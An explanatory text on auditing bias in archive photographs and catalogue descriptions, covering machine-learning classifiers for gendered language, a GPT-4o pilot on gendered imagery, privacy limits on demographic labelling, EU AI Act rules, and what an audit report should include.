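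A group that appears often in an archive may still have been treated badly, since portraits include police photographs of suspects. For *The Real Face of White Australia*, Tim Sherratt and Kate Bagnall extracted faces from immigration records that officials kept under laws meant to limit non-European immigration. Non-European people would probably be heavily overrepresented in those records compared with a census, because the government was trying to keep them out.

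### Omissions and stereotypes in catalogue text

Catalogue descriptions affect which people researchers can find. In *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, Havens, Bach and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to flag gender bias in such text, using 11,888 descriptions from the University of Edinburgh's archives. Five people had labelled the descriptions for stereotypes and for omissions, where the text leaves out someone's identity or contribution. For example, one description of a group portrait names three artists and writers but calls the fourth person only Picasso's "mistress".

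Omissions were harder to detect than stereotypes, even though the training data contained more than twice as many examples of them. One of the best versions of the classifier missed about 43% of the omissions that people had marked, compared with 23% of the stereotypes. Recognising an omission can require knowledge that isn't in the description, whereas a stereotype is present in the words.

The human labels weren't a firm standard, because agreement among the coders averaged only about 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both kinds of bias. The classifier scored higher, but its score measured agreement with the coders' combined labels, so this doesn't mean that it recognises bias better than people do.

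Havens and colleagues then discussed the results with ten archivists, librarians and curators from the university. The group disagreed about a description that listed housekeeping among a woman's interests. One participant thought calling this a stereotype could be unjust to someone who had made housekeeping her life's work. Another thought the real problem was that the description reduced the woman's reading to "general interests".

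They also found bias in the labels themselves. The "occupation" label applied to job titles but not to housekeeping, so a researcher who used it to compare women's and men's work would leave out much of what women did.

Participants didn't want software to remove biased language. One had identified a woman in a painting partly because the catalogue called her "Mrs", and learned that her money had helped the couple build an art collection. If the description had been neutral, she might have remained unidentified. Participants were more interested in using the classifiers to choose which descriptions a person should review.

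### Asking a language model whether a picture is biased

A vision-language model can review both a picture and its caption, but its answer depends heavily on the question. In *Bias Detection in Cultural Heritage Metadata*, Oddi, Romagna and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which is no longer current, on 50 pictures and captions from the Italian Ministry of Culture's catalogue. The test was a pilot for IMAGES, a project on gender and ethnic stereotypes in art and culture.

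Asked whether each of 50 pictures contained gender or ethnic bias, GPT-4o reported gender bias in all of them. This may be roughly right, because the researchers had selected the pictures with keywords such as "woman", "servant" and "family" to find likely stereotypes. But since GPT-4o reported gender bias every time, the test can't show whether it would ever judge a picture to be free of it.

GPT-4o reported gender bias in 37 of the 50 captions when asked an open question. When the researchers gave it a list of specific signs, such as describing women with diminutives, it found only two instances and the human coders found one. The two methods measured different things, because with the open question the model often evaluated the scene described in the caption instead of the wording.

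The researchers also gave the model a list of signs to look for in the pictures.

| Sign of gender bias | Pictures marked by people | Pictures marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A woman is naked or mostly undressed | 25 | 24 |
| A woman looks away from the picture | 25 | 7 |
| A woman's head is bowed | 18 | 6 |
| A woman caresses herself | 10 | 0 |
| Women stand still while men act | 4 | 9 |

GPT-4o matched people's totals for nudity but missed most of the subtler signs, including the gaze and posture that Goffman and later coders studied. It also marked one picture as showing passive women and active men, although the picture contained no men. The picture, on the packaging of a pastry tool, showed a woman and two girls decorating a cake together.

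Similar totals can hide disagreement too. The 24 pictures that GPT-4o marked for nudity aren't necessarily among the 25 that people marked. An auditor would need to compare the answers picture by picture.

### When an audit needs private information

To find out whether software works equally well for everyone, auditors need to know which group each person belongs to. Collecting that information can violate the privacy of the people the audit is meant to protect.

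IBM ran into this problem with Diversity in Faces, a collection of Flickr photographs that it withdrew after people sued under an Illinois privacy law. The photographers' licences allowed reuse, but that did not mean the people in the pictures had consented. People also sued Microsoft and Google for using the dataset. Xiang pointed out in 2024 that other large Flickr collections had not led to lawsuits, though they did less to help researchers check for bias.

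Researchers could instead pay people to supply pictures and give informed consent. Xiang thinks this is generally the best approach but warns that it is expensive and often produces similar, staged-looking photographs. This approach doesn't work for an existing archive, where many of the people pictured are unidentified or dead.

### What EU law allows

The European Union's AI Act restricts some of the labelling that audits rely on. *Article 5* (2024) bans systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to sort individual people by race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life.

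This ban doesn't cover software that only labels people as women or men, because gender isn't on the list. Race is on it, but the article exempts the labelling or filtering of "lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images". An auditor who labels perceived race in a lawfully obtained collection can therefore rely on the exemption. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28* interprets the exemption as covering only labelling that is strictly necessary, although those words don't appear in it. Pictures copied from the web are a harder case because the auditor may not have acquired them lawfully.

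The exemption also doesn't override data protection law, which specially protects information about racial or ethnic origin. In 2026 the EU made it easier to use such information to look for bias. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, amendments to the AI Act came into force on 27 July. They also added two prohibitions to Article 5 that began to apply on 2 December, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains.

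Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new Article 4a, which allows, as an exception, organisations that provide or use AI systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. For high-risk systems, they may do so only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit reuse, keep the data secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

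These conditions protect people, but deletion makes an audit harder to check, because the labels may no longer exist if another researcher later doubts the result. Auditors can reduce this problem by publishing totals and error rates that don't identify anyone. It is also unclear how far Article 4a helps a historian who wants to measure bias in a newspaper archive, because old photographs aren't an AI system that anyone can correct.

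### What a sound audit reports

A reader can judge a gap only if the auditor explains where it came from. A short report on the invented engineers' archive could contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Women are 20% of the pictured engineers, compared with 10% of the workforce and 30% of qualified applicants in the same years |
| Selection | The online collection includes 100 of the 140 people catalogued as engineers, and the archive digitised its women's history photographs first |
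| Error rates by group | In a sample labelled by hand, the software was right for 95% of women and 97% of men, with separate figures for offices and building sites |
| Size of the gap | Ten points above the workforce and ten below the applicants, with a margin of error of about eight points |
| Review | Two archivists and three retired engineers examined the pictures and the interpretation |

The auditor should also say whether the share has been corrected for labelling errors and, if the gap came from an open-ended search, how many other comparisons the search made. The eight-point margin covers only chance, calculated as if the 100 people were a random sample, and does not account for the women whom the cataloguer mistook for secretaries.

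Selection is often the hardest item to complete, because institutions don't always record their choices. For *Memory Institutions Meet AI*, Famularo and Denton (2024) asked the Metropolitan Museum of Art for documentation of how it had made its open dataset covering hundreds of thousands of objects. The museum referred them to its terms and conditions, articles and answers to common questions. Famularo and Denton recommend that institutions assess the effects of their choices while building a dataset and publish a full account of how they made it. Without such an account, the auditor should say that it is missing and limit the conclusion to the pictures available.

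Reviewers should include people who know the collection and, where possible, people from the communities it shows. Stuber describes a project that combined facial recognition software with help from local Black residents to identify people in about 80,000 photographs Teenie Harris took of Black life in Pittsburgh.

But community members may disagree with the people in the records. One of the Edinburgh participants described a historical record in which someone called themselves a "Highland traveler". A present-day member of the community asked the archive to replace the term, which many now consider offensive. The participants favoured keeping both the old and new terms and explaining the context, even if the description became awkward to read. An auditor can likewise report conflicting interpretations of a gap, explain their context and state who held each one.
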